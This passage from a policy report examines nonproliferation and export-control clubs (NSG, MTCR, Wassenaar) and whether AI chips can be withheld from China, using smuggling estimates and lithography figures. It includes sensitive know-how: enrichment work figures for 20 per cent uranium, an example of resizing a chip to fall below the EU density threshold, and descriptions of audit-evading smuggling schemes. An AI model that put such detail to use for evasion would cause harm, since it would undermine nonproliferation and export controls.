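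**India.** The 1992 condition barred the sale of reactors and fuel to India, which has nuclear weapons but counts under the NPT as a state without them. When Washington and New Delhi announced in 2005 that they wanted nuclear trade, both American law and the NSG's guidelines stood in the way. Congress moved first, passing an act that President George W. Bush signed on 18 December 2006. The act let him waive several requirements of the Atomic Energy Act for India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*.

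The NSG took until September 2008 to agree on an exemption for India. Pacific Forum (2019) recounts that Bush reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, before the third day of talks. The Chinese delegation stayed away from the last session, and after three hours the chair announced a consensus. In return, India was separating its civilian plants from its military ones, placing the civilian ones under safeguards, and continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests. Negotiators said the text did not mention testing directly. It relied on an existing paragraph of the guidelines, under which the participants would meet after a test and decide by consensus whether to end cooperation. Any supplier with a contract in India could therefore block a joint decision to stop.

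Other suppliers followed quickly. By 2017, according to Hibbs, there were contracts or agreements with France, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada, and the outline of an American deal for six reactors that may have been worth more than $20 billion. The binding statute had been easier to change than the voluntary guideline, because Congress needed only a majority, while the NSG needed every member to agree.

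The same condition applied to Pakistan. On joining the NSG in 2004, China said it would keep fuelling the two reactors it had already sold for the Chashma site, but disclosed no plans for more. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that more were coming, and that China would announce them only after the Indian deal had gone through. In 2010 China told the group about two further reactors and claimed that an old cooperation pact covered them. The United States objected, and China produced no contract to support its claim. China has since expanded the work to Karachi, and the group as a whole has stopped pursuing the matter. No other supplier has sold Pakistan a reactor since the 1992 condition, but Russia had already used the same argument for India.

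The IAEA safeguards the imported reactors in India and Pakistan. The NPT obliges suppliers to insist on this, while only a guideline asks them to require safeguards on everything else the buyer owns. Suppliers kept to the treaty requirement but not to the guideline. This is the best evidence in the record that harder rules hold better, but it is weakened by the fact that India and Pakistan were willing to accept inspectors at imported power reactors, so suppliers lost no sales by insisting on them.

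**American drones.** The MTCR's presumption of denial covers drones able to carry 500 kilograms 300 kilometres. The United States began asking its partners to relax this rule in 2017, and in July 2020 it exempted slower drones without their agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) reports that the Biden administration kept the policy. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The MTCR doesn't cover fighters, so the presumption of denial no longer applies to these drones.

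It is hard to show that other countries copied Washington, because some were already selling such drones. Press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters. Neither is a partner, although China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines. An Emirati official denied in 2018 that his country made or exported such drones. CSIS argues that American restraint created competitors by encouraging drone industries in Turkey, South Korea and Israel.

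The precedent is easier to see in Washington. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that the drone change could legitimise looser controls on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. In 2025, CSIS called for something close to that. A partner that followed the American example would face no sanctions under the 1990 law, because its own government would have authorised the sales.

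Under the 2011 criteria, suppliers should not transfer enrichment technology to a state without an Additional Protocol, with an allowance for Argentina and Brazil. The United States led the campaign for those criteria, but in July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not require the protocol and could let the kingdom enrich uranium to 20 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026). A bilateral safeguards agreement takes the protocol's place, but its extra checks apply only at declared sites where the two countries cooperate, while the protocol's main purpose is to let inspectors look for undeclared sites.

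A plant that enriches natural uranium to the 90 per cent that bomb designers want does about nine-tenths of the work in reaching 20 per cent. Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes 4,800 separative work units, but a state that already held some 114 kilograms of 20 per cent uranium would need only about 460. Two thousand simple centrifuges would then finish in under three months instead of 2.4 years.

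The guidelines cover transfers, so signing the agreement did not break them. Washington would break them if it licensed enrichment equipment while Saudi Arabia still lacked the protocol. In November the Arms Control Association was still calling the agreement "proposed", and it is too early to say whether other suppliers will follow. Russia and China are both seeking reactor customers around the world and could offer the same terms, and the United States would be badly placed to object.

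### Treaties are broken too

Defenders of the clubs can reply that binding law has not worked better. Iraq, Libya and Iran violated safeguards obligations while parties to the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. By comparison, the exceptions for India and Pakistan involved countries that already had nuclear weapons. Officials from NSG governments told Hibbs they were broadly confident that no participating supplier would willingly approve trigger-list exports to a proliferator.

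The NPT's own parties have also failed to agree at their last three reviews of the treaty, in 2015, 2022 and 2026. After four weeks of talks at the UN, the 2026 conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that he would not put the final text forward for adoption. Geo News (2026) reports that negotiators had already removed a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", expressions of concern about North Korea's programme, and a call for talks on a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. Experts it cites think the NPT will continue, but with less legitimacy.

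The comparison helps the defenders less than it seems to, because both kinds of arrangement can outlast a bad period in diplomacy. A failed conference is not a breach, and the duty to accept inspectors was the same on 23 May as a month earlier. The parties had also ended the 1980, 1990 and 2005 reviews without an agreed outcome. The NSG's guidelines similarly stayed in place for thirteen years in which the group did not meet.

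The IAEA and the suppliers' group differ in how they can respond to a suspected breach. When Iran concealed nuclear work, the IAEA's Board could examine the inspectors' findings, declare Iran in non-compliance, and refer the case to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. When China claimed that an old pact covered new reactors, the other suppliers could only disagree. An independent body could at least have asked for the contract and ruled on China's claim.

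Defenders can fairly reply that a treaty enforced by the Security Council would probably not have stopped any of the countries involved. The United States and China, which wanted the exceptions, both have vetoes there, as do Russia and France, which joined the United States in pressing for India's exception. Harder rules would have made the breaches easier to establish, which has some value, but would have done much less to prevent them.

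### Which supports exist for chips

The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can all prosecute chip smugglers under their export laws. But chip controls have no equivalent of the IAEA, and most methods for checking what a data centre is doing are still at the research stage. No treaty obliges chip buyers to accept checks of any kind. Resolution 1540 does not cover computing, and China could veto any resolution that did.

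American pressure on chip suppliers is stronger than any that backed the missile club. The 1990 law required a finding that a sale had contributed to missiles, and it exempted sales that a partner had licensed. Under the foreign direct product rule, Washington can block a sale without such a finding, even if the Dutch government has approved it. The allies' cooperation on chips since 2022 is poor evidence of whether informal clubs work, because they have cooperated under this threat.

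Evidence that a club can work without such supports has to come from cases that lack them. Wassenaar's participants should already have some of that evidence in their files, because a government that sells a sensitive item within three years of another's refusal must report the sale to the rest. If such sales were rare, the commitment alone would have restrained suppliers who were free to sell and had little to fear. Frequent sales would be harder to interpret, because Wassenaar's rules allow them.

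The clearest test of whether Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools depend on American pressure would come if Washington relaxed its own controls. It has already done so for some AI processors by clearing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Suppose it also began licensing American etching and deposition tools for China's advanced plants and stopped pressing its allies to refuse theirs. If the Dutch and Japanese governments still refused, American pressure could not be the reason.

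## Whether a club that needs unanimity can survive a hostile member

The United States can press the Dutch government to tighten Dutch rules, but it cannot add a chip to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list if Russia objects, because all 42 participants have to agree to a change. Most of them have imposed sanctions on Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet their diplomats still meet Russia's in Vienna every year to decide which goods should need an export licence.

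### Why the others can neither outvote nor expel Russia

If 41 governments want to add a type of chip to the list and Russia doesn't, the proposal fails, and its sponsors can try again at the next plenary, a year later. Adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

The arrangement has no procedure for expelling a participant. According to CSIS, removing Russia would take a unanimous decision, so Russia would have to vote for its own removal. Russia is also unlikely to leave, because it values the status of membership and uses its seat to keep the club from acting against it. Trying to force it out could drive away other participants. The only precedent CSIS offers is from another body, the South American trade bloc Mercosur, which suspended Venezuela indefinitely in 2016 over human rights.

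Russia also has a practical reason to object. The EU bans the sale to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, according to the National Law Review (2026), and the EU updates that list every year to include whatever Wassenaar has added. A Russian diplomat who accepted a new entry would in effect be agreeing to an embargo on more goods.

### What Russia blocked and what it accepted

Wassenaar does not publish its deliberations, so the evidence of Russian vetoes is second-hand. The European Commission's 2024 white paper on export controls referred only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that the club had failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022, and that participants had discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) there and later controlled them by other means. Outsiders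 cannot tell whether Russia alone opposed any particular proposal, and other governments may sometimes have been content to let it take the blame.

Participants updated the control lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to the chairs' statements for those years, though the 2022 plenary reported only that work on the lists had "progressed". The law firm Akin writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since the invasion, which is too strong if it means that nothing changed.

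All 42 governments, Russia included, agreed the list changes of December 2025. During that year they also revised their advice to companies on compliance and briefed non-participating states on recent list changes, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement. The EU has since copied the list changes into its own law, and the National Law Review gives the figures:

| Item | Licence needed before | Licence needed now |
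|---|---|---|
| Single-mode industrial lasers (general threshold) | Above 1 kilowatt | Above 2 kilowatts |
| Multimode industrial lasers (general threshold) | Above 2 kilowatts, or 1 for the most efficient | Above 3 kilowatts |
| Rechargeable battery cells | Above 350 watt-hours per kilogram | Above 500 watt-hours per kilogram |
| Underwater vision and lighting systems | Yes | No |

All four changes loosened controls. The National Law Review's examples of tighter controls come from the Australia Group, the club for chemical and biological goods, which does not include Russia. The group now controls automated machines that can build DNA or RNA chains longer than 500 bases, down from 1,500. One would expect this contrast if Russia were blocking new restrictions and letting relaxations through. But these are only one year's changes, and governments have ordinary reasons to relax a threshold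 once a product becomes common in industry.

The club's participants were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, but no chair's statement from that plenary appears to be public yet.

### Parallel lists and the American licence exception

Governments that wanted the blocked entries began adopting them on their own. Between February and October 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all tightened national controls on semiconductors, quantum computing or both. These were plurilateral controls, which willing states adopt in parallel without a formal decision by a club. Norway added controls in October and explained that they would work only if as many countries as possible introduced the same ones.

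The United States gave its partners a reason to match its list. On 6 September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced new licence requirements, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls. For example, an American firm can sell a quantum component to an Australian laboratory without an individual licence if Australia controls the same component. If Australia controls some American-listed items but not this one, the firm has to apply. A government that copies an American entry therefore saves its own importers time. According to CSIS, eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), and the exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country was eligible for each.

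The exception is much less confrontational than the foreign direct product rule, which Washington uses to apply American law to foreign goods. CSIS notes that Washington could return to such measures if partners failed to adopt equivalent controls. The exception also depends on officials knowing which companies make the technology, because buyers can turn to any important producer that a control misses.

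Parallel national lists do not create the reporting duty that comes with a club listing, because Wassenaar's participants report refusals only for goods on Wassenaar's lists. If Japan refuses to export a chip that is on its national list but not on the club's, the arrangement does not require it to tell Canada. Two governments with identical national lists can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same buyer without either finding out.

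### The EU's 500 series

National lists caused a problem inside the EU because goods move freely between member states. In 2024 a French firm needed a licence to export certain quantum equipment outside the EU, but it could sell the equipment to a customer in a member state with no such control, and that customer could then export it. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, used this kind of loophole to argue for a single set of EU controls.

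EU law already offered a partial remedy. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that member states notify the Commission of their national lists, the Commission publishes them, and any other member state may then require a licence for the listed items. But each government has to choose to do so.

As a fuller remedy, the Commission's white paper proposed adding blocked items to the EU's common list once every member state had committed to controlling them. The member states told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all made that commitment. The new entries took effect that November, numbered in the 500s to separate them from entries agreed in the clubs. This "500 series" includes 3A501, which covers electronic components.

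On 15 April 2026 the member states informed the Commission of a second set of commitments. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288 put them into law on 20 November. It added machines that deposit thin layers of molybdenum or ruthenium on chips, equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in EUV lithography, and machines that clean single wafers. It also added items that have little to do with computing, including gas-turbine know-how and equipment for 3D-printing explosive devices.

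This route was quicker than the official one. The second set of commitments became EU law in about seven months, while the changes that all 42 Wassenaar participants agreed in December 2025 took more than eleven months and became law through the same regulation. The EU's entries are also legally binding in every member state.

### A worked example: the data-centre chip

The most important addition for AI concerns mid-range processors. The 2025 entry already covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 6,000. American regulators define TPP as a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 150 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2,400.

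Since 20 November 2026 the EU has also controlled chips designed for data centres that have a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic. Without the density condition, a seller could get round a limit on TPP alone by offering three chips of 2,400 instead of one of 7,200, and a data centre could connect them.

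The chips in the table are invented. The last column refers to a similar entry that South Korea brought into force on 1 September 2026. Yulchon's *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026) describes that entry.

| Chip | TPP | Logic area | Density | Covered by the EU entry? | Covered by the Korean entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, for data centres | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | Yes | No |
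| B, for data centres | 2,400 | 480 mm² | 5.0 | No | No |
| C, for gaming computers | 2,400 | 400 mm² | 6.0 | No | No |
| D, for data centres | 5,000 | 1,000 mm² | 5.0 | No | No |
| E, for data centres | 6,400 | 1,600 mm² | 4.0 | Yes | Yes |

Chips A and B do the same amount of computing and differ only in area. The designer of chip A could avoid the EU entry with 406 square millimetres instead of 480, because the density would already fall to 5.91. Only logic made with the more advanced, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, so the designer could not attach a cheap piece of older silicon, but an extra 6 square millimetres of advanced logic costs little. Avoiding the entry is harder for more powerful chips. At a TPP of 5,000, the designer would need about 845 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a standard lithography scanner can print in one exposure, and would probably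 have to join two pieces of silicon.

The parallel lists do not match. The American threshold is 4,800 and the European and Korean threshold is 6,000, so an American exporter would need a licence for chip D, but a European or Korean exporter would not under these entries. Yulchon warns that American law might still apply to the Korean chip because of the technology behind it. South Korea also has no density test, so its entry does not cover chip A, although it has the same threshold and 3A501 number as the EU's. The shared threshold and number suggest that officials worked from a common draft and then changed it at home.

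### What allied law allows without a Wassenaar decision

Published accounts disagree about where these entries came from. The Brussels Times reported that EU governments had accepted the extra commitments "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", while the National Law Review describes them as outside the clubs' consensus decisions. Yulchon describes South Korea's chip controls as part of about 80 updates that the four clubs adopted.

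The wording of the first regulation mostly resolves the disagreement. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) records that the member states all accepted the further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". EU governments made the promise as participants, but the club itself adopted nothing. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) likewise says that the clubs could not agree unanimously on these matters and that the EU's member states endorsed them. Yulchon's description is probably imprecise, since South Korea's chip entry is numbered in the series the EU uses for items the clubs did not adopt.

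The awkward phrase has a legal purpose. The EU's dual-use regulation lets the Commission amend the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted under the clubs or in treaties, so the Commission cannot add a chip just because it considers the chip dangerous. If it can treat parallel promises by participating governments as commitments under Wassenaar, it can add the chip without Russia's agreement.

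A company that lost sales could challenge this in court. It might argue that a commitment made "as members" of a club must be one the club has agreed to. It could also point out that Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so at least one member state cannot have made the promise in that capacity. The Commission could answer that every national government consented, and that neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents those governments, used its right to object. The Commission's answer seems stronger politically, but a judge might give more weight to the text.

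The Commission regards this as an ordinary use of its power. In its July 2026 *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, it listed the 2025 regulation among seven it had adopted under the same authority and asked to keep the power for another five years.

Other allies have fewer legal difficulties. The United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Norway have all controlled items without waiting for the club, and in November 2025 the United Kingdom also adopted the EU's additions, according to Shibolet's *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. EU governments can also list items nationally on grounds of public security. The Russian veto therefore never prevented an allied government from requiring a licence for a chip, but it kept blocked items off the EU's common list until 2025 and still keeps them off Wassenaar's.

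### A dead club or a drafting room

These events could mean that Wassenaar is finished as a place for controlling new technology. Japan's trade ministry wrote in April 2024 that the export control framework was "at a turning point" and suggested working more closely with countries outside the clubs, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. American interest has also declined. According to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly limited staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and officials' contacts with foreign governments in March 2025. If the largest participant stays away and the most important proposals fail, the annual updates on lasers and parachutes might be only maintenance.

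The other reading is that the club now drafts controls for a smaller coalition. Specialists from supplier governments still work out technical definitions there, and when Russia blocks the result, governments adopt the text themselves. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter summary from SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, supports this reading. It attributes a growing number of national and EU controls to items that participants first proposed in Wassenaar. Two of the most important chip suppliers also chaired club bodies in 2026, South Korea the plenary and the Netherlands the experts' group.

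The drafting-room account fits the evidence better. A detailed EU regulation came seven months after a second set of commitments, which would be hard to explain if the experts had started from nothing, and the Korean and EU entries are too alike to be coincidental. SIPRI also found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing arrangements. But the arrangement works as a drafting room only if a member brings drafts, and for chips that has often been the United States. It also gives Russia an early view of proposed controls, including the technical limits at which its opponents think a product becomes dangerous.

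A blocked entry also reaches fewer countries than an agreed one. In his *General Debate Statement* (2026) to an August conference on the Arms Trade Treaty, György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, called Wassenaar's lists "a global standard" and said the club held regular discussions with 45 partner countries. Entries in the 500 series do not have that standing. As Wassenaar members, India, Mexico, South Africa and Turkey would have been politically committed to an agreed chip entry, but they have made no such commitment to the EU's. Some countries will still adopt the entries by copying the EU list. Norway makes that list part of its own regulations, as Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains, and many governments outside the clubs follow it too.

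The allies could work around Russia because it makes no advanced AI chips or chipmaking equipment, so a parallel list without Russia leaves buyers with no new source of supply. The same method would fail in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where Russia also vetoes new entries, because Russia is a major exporter of reactors and nuclear fuel. If the other participants agreed on tighter conditions without it, a buyer could buy from Russia instead. An informal club can therefore survive with a shorter common list if a hostile member only obstructs, but it is in much more trouble if that member is also a supplier.

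### A Wassenaar without Russia

American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The options were to try to expel Russia or to continue without it, but the officials reached no conclusion. Industry groups were also divided. The VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 mechanical engineering companies, wanted participants to carry out the proposals discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own regime.

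Refounding the club would be fairly simple legally, because there is no treaty to withdraw from. The other 41 governments could leave together, adopt the same documents under a new name and carry on without Russia. They could then restore common lists and refusal notices for chips, which national controls adopted in parallel do not provide.

The practical obstacles to replacing the Wassenaar Arrangement are larger. CSIS points out that many countries rely on its dual-use lists, so dissolving it could undermine their domestic laws. India and Turkey might decline to join a body that others had set up to exclude Russia, which would leave the new body with fewer suppliers than the old one. European governments also worried that a new group would appear to target China and expose them to retaliation. SIPRI judged that proposals for alternative arrangements had gained little traction by June 2026.

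Removing one government would also leave the consensus rule in place, so any of the remaining 41 could still block an entry for its own reasons. A refounded club could decide by majority, but unless its rules were binding, an outvoted government could go on selling. Consensus at least shows which suppliers intend to comply. A smaller group of chip producers, which CSIS also mentions, would have less trouble agreeing because fewer members would have a reason to object.

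### Whether China should join

China applied to join the Australia Group, the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement in the 2000s. According to SIPRI, members' concerns about its proliferation record stalled the applications, and China then lost interest. Wassenaar's participants reviewed current membership applications again in December 2025, though the chair's statement did not name the applicants.

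SIPRI suggests reconsidering China's applications. Since 2023 Beijing has imposed controls on critical minerals and related technology that go far beyond the clubs' lists, and it has used them to retaliate against the United States and Japan. SIPRI thinks small steps towards including China might encourage it to step back from such controls and eventually align its rules with the common lists. China is a large supplier of industrial goods, so its agreement would block far more sales than Russia's does. SIPRI concedes this is "highly challenging" at present.

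For chips, the objections to admitting China to Wassenaar look decisive. China could block any new entry on the control list, as Russia does, and the other participants could not expel it. It would be voting on controls that mainly affect Chinese buyers. Wassenaar's reporting rules also cover only exports to countries outside the arrangement, so if China joined, the Netherlands would no longer have to tell the others when it refused to license the export of a listed machine to a Chinese firm.

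Missiles and drones are a better place to begin, since China already exports armed drones and has promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines. Membership would give the partners a regular forum for questioning China's sales and would extend the regime's no-undercut policy to China. Admitting China would still require unanimity, so Washington alone could block it.

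## Whether chip suppliers can still deny access

Allied governments can work around Russia's veto on chip controls because Russia has no advanced chips to sell. Their cooperation achieves little if the buyer gets the chips anyway, and by 2026 there was plenty of evidence that China was getting many. Chinese firms had several hundred lithography machines, a growing AI chip industry and hundreds of thousands of smuggled Nvidia processors, and they rented more processors in foreign data centres. But buyers also evaded the nuclear and missile controls, which still seem to have caused delays. Are chips easier or harder to withhold than centrifuges and missiles?

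### Chips compared with centrifuges and missiles

| | Gas centrifuges | Ballistic missiles | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Many firms in many countries can make parts | Few sell complete missiles, many make parts | Five governments have jurisdiction over nearly all advanced chips and equipment outside China |
| Copying | Within reach of most states for simple designs | Slow, often starting from an imported missile | Very hard, because it takes an advanced factory |
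| Loss of value with age | Very slow | Slow | Fast, within a few years |
| Civilian market | Small (reactor fuel) | Small (space launches) | Enormous |
| Smuggling | Easy for parts | Hard for whole missiles, easier for parts | Easy, since a server fits on a pallet |
| Use at a distance | No | No | Yes, by renting |

The first two rows favour the suppliers. Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build a simple centrifuge unaided. Copying an Nvidia processor, however, takes a factory that can print its circuits, and only ASML sells the best machine for that, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* that EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for deep ultraviolet (DUV), so it can print finer patterns in fewer steps.

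AI chips become outdated quickly, which helps suppliers because a stock of smuggled chips falls further behind with each new Nvidia generation, so the buyer has to keep smuggling. A centrifuge design from the 1970s, by contrast, can still enrich uranium. But control lists go out of date just as fast as the chips, which helps buyers.

The large civilian market for AI chips makes it easier for a buyer to evade controls. An order for centrifuge parts looks odd from most customers, but AI chips sell by the million, so a licensing officer has to pick out front companies from among many real data-centre firms. Chipmaking equipment is also hard to deny because it has civilian uses. Hindustan Times reports that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. It makes them on DUV machines, the same kind that can produce AI processors, so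 refusing the machines would also tighten the supply of chips for those products.

Renting chips has no close equivalent in the older controls. A country can pay a foreign plant to enrich uranium, but the uranium still has to be shipped back in a container that inspectors can find. A Chinese firm that rents chips in Malaysia can download its trained model, so there is no shipment to inspect.

Leaks may also matter less for chips than for centrifuges. A government needs only one working enrichment plant to build a bomb, while the benefit of computing power depends largely on how much rivals have. The United States could therefore tolerate a good deal of smuggling and keep its lead. But keeping a lead does little to address the risk that someone will train a particular dangerous model. About 32,000 chips of the 2022 generation, running for 90 days, could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations.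 By the best public estimate, smugglers have moved about twenty times that many into China, though not to a single owner.

### China's lithography machines and their yield

Chinese factories own at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. A Russian technology article, *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) ("China has accumulated 343 ASML machines for making 7-nm chips"), gives an American research centre's breakdown of the machines, all of which are immersion scanners. About 270 are NXT:1980i models, 28 are newer and about 45 are older.

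The Dutch government has required a licence to export the NXT:1980i since September 2024, but this hardly changed the number Chinese firms imported, which was about 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. Officials may have steered the machines towards less advanced factories, but the machines can be moved to other factories later. China's share of ASML's immersion scanner deliveries was 26 per cent in 2022 and rose to between 60 and 70 per cent from early 2024 to early 2026.

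The same research centre estimates that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, if the factory had the other equipment it needed. At that rate, the 270 machines could support 27 million a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, put Huawei's output at two million AI chips in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Factories also use the scanners to make many other products, but the number of scanners does not seem to limit China's AI chip output now.

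Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a more likely limit. Industry insiders told Hindustan Times that making advanced chips on these older machines yields about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. Suppose a silicon wafer has room for 60 large processors:

| | Working chips per wafer | Wafers for 1,000 working chips |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent yield | 48 | 21 |
| 40 per cent yield | 24 | 42 |

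The Chinese factory needs about 21 extra wafers for every thousand chips, twice the usual number. Each wafer also spends longer in the scanners because DUV light has to print the finest layers in several passes. A state that subsidises its chipmakers can bear the cost, but it needs twice the factory capacity for the same output. David Dai of the broker Bernstein thinks Chinese chipmakers have also reached the smallest features that their current tools can print.

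Chinese-made scanners would remove one source of China's dependence. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, relays a report in The Information that a state-backed Shanghai company has begun mass-producing immersion scanners. SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were due to receive the first in 2026. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The new report relies on two unnamed people, and nobody has published the machines' speed or accuracy. Still, it casts doubt on the mid-2030s forecast, and planners should not rely on that date.

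### The gap in chips and the gap in models

Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. On the rough assumption that the best chips double in power every two years, the current gap puts Huawei four and a half to six years behind. Hudson also finds that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still trails Nvidia's 2022 H100, which is consistent with that estimate.

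The difference in total output is larger, because Huawei makes weaker chips and fewer of them. Hudson cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that American output in 2026 will be equivalent to 6.89 million B300s (a recent Nvidia chip) and Huawei's to between 62,000 and 160,000, or 1 to 2 per cent as much. The Council on Foreign Relations puts Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, even with the generous production figures. Both think tanks favour strict controls, but their numbers would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion that Huawei produces far less.

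Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, concludes that Huawei cannot close the gap this decade even if it and China's memory makers meet their plans. Huawei's main hope is to stack layers of circuits, and it plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship one in 2028, on a more advanced process.

Chinese AI models have trailed the leaders by much less than Chinese chips have. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, and R1 did about as well as OpenAI's model on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on roughly 2,000 H800s, chips that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 American rules.

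So a lag of years in hardware has sometimes become a lag of months in software, partly because developers can learn from published methods and from the output of rival models. Chinese laboratories also do not depend on Chinese chips. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, according to financing filings cited in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). The company disputes the filings. A good Chinese model is therefore poor evidence that Huawei's chips are good enough.

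### How analysts estimate smuggling

In most of the alleged schemes, a little-known firm in Southeast Asia orders servers for a data centre, and the manufacturer legally ships them there. Brokers then send them on to Hong Kong or mainland China, where reselling them is not illegal. If the manufacturer sends auditors, the firm shows them other equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* describes the American indictment of three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly used substitute servers and moved identification labels to fool audits. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging to export 130 servers on papers that named Japan as the destination, and say 74 of them reached China.

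The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's computing power but only 3 per cent of the world's.

Epoch AI approached the number from two directions. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then allowed for allegations that might be false or overstated and for smuggling that nobody had detected. As a simplified version, suppose 130,000 of those chips really arrived:

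- If investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, Epoch AI's middle assumption, the total would be 520,000.
- If they had found 10 per cent, it would be 1.3 million.
- If they had found 80 per cent, it would be about 160,000.

The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows. Epoch AI partly based its figure on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000). The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is reassuring, but the ranges are so wide that the methods were unlikely to contradict each other.

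| | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025) | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | "Recent years" | 1.5 gigawatts of hardware | Not given |

These four estimates are not all independent. Zakaria projected the figure from CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, into 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from CNAS. SemiAnalysis used its own model of chip production and destinations. Tom's Hardware converts SemiAnalysis's gigawatts into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by counting only the chips' own power. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts per chip, to include servers and cooling, gives about 1.1 million, which is within Epoch AI's range.

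Juniewicz compared customs data in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At roughly $30,000 a chip, the price implied by the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 100,000 chips on one route. Some of the difference may arise because countries often classify the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million, which suggests that little of the trade appears in those records.

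The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to settle even a single allegation. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, and Nvidia's auditors found about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the rest. Megaspeed denies smuggling. However, Grunewald notes that two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Epoch AI's total depends heavily on this case, because Megaspeed's missing chips make up over a third of the alleged diversions.

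### Renting chips abroad

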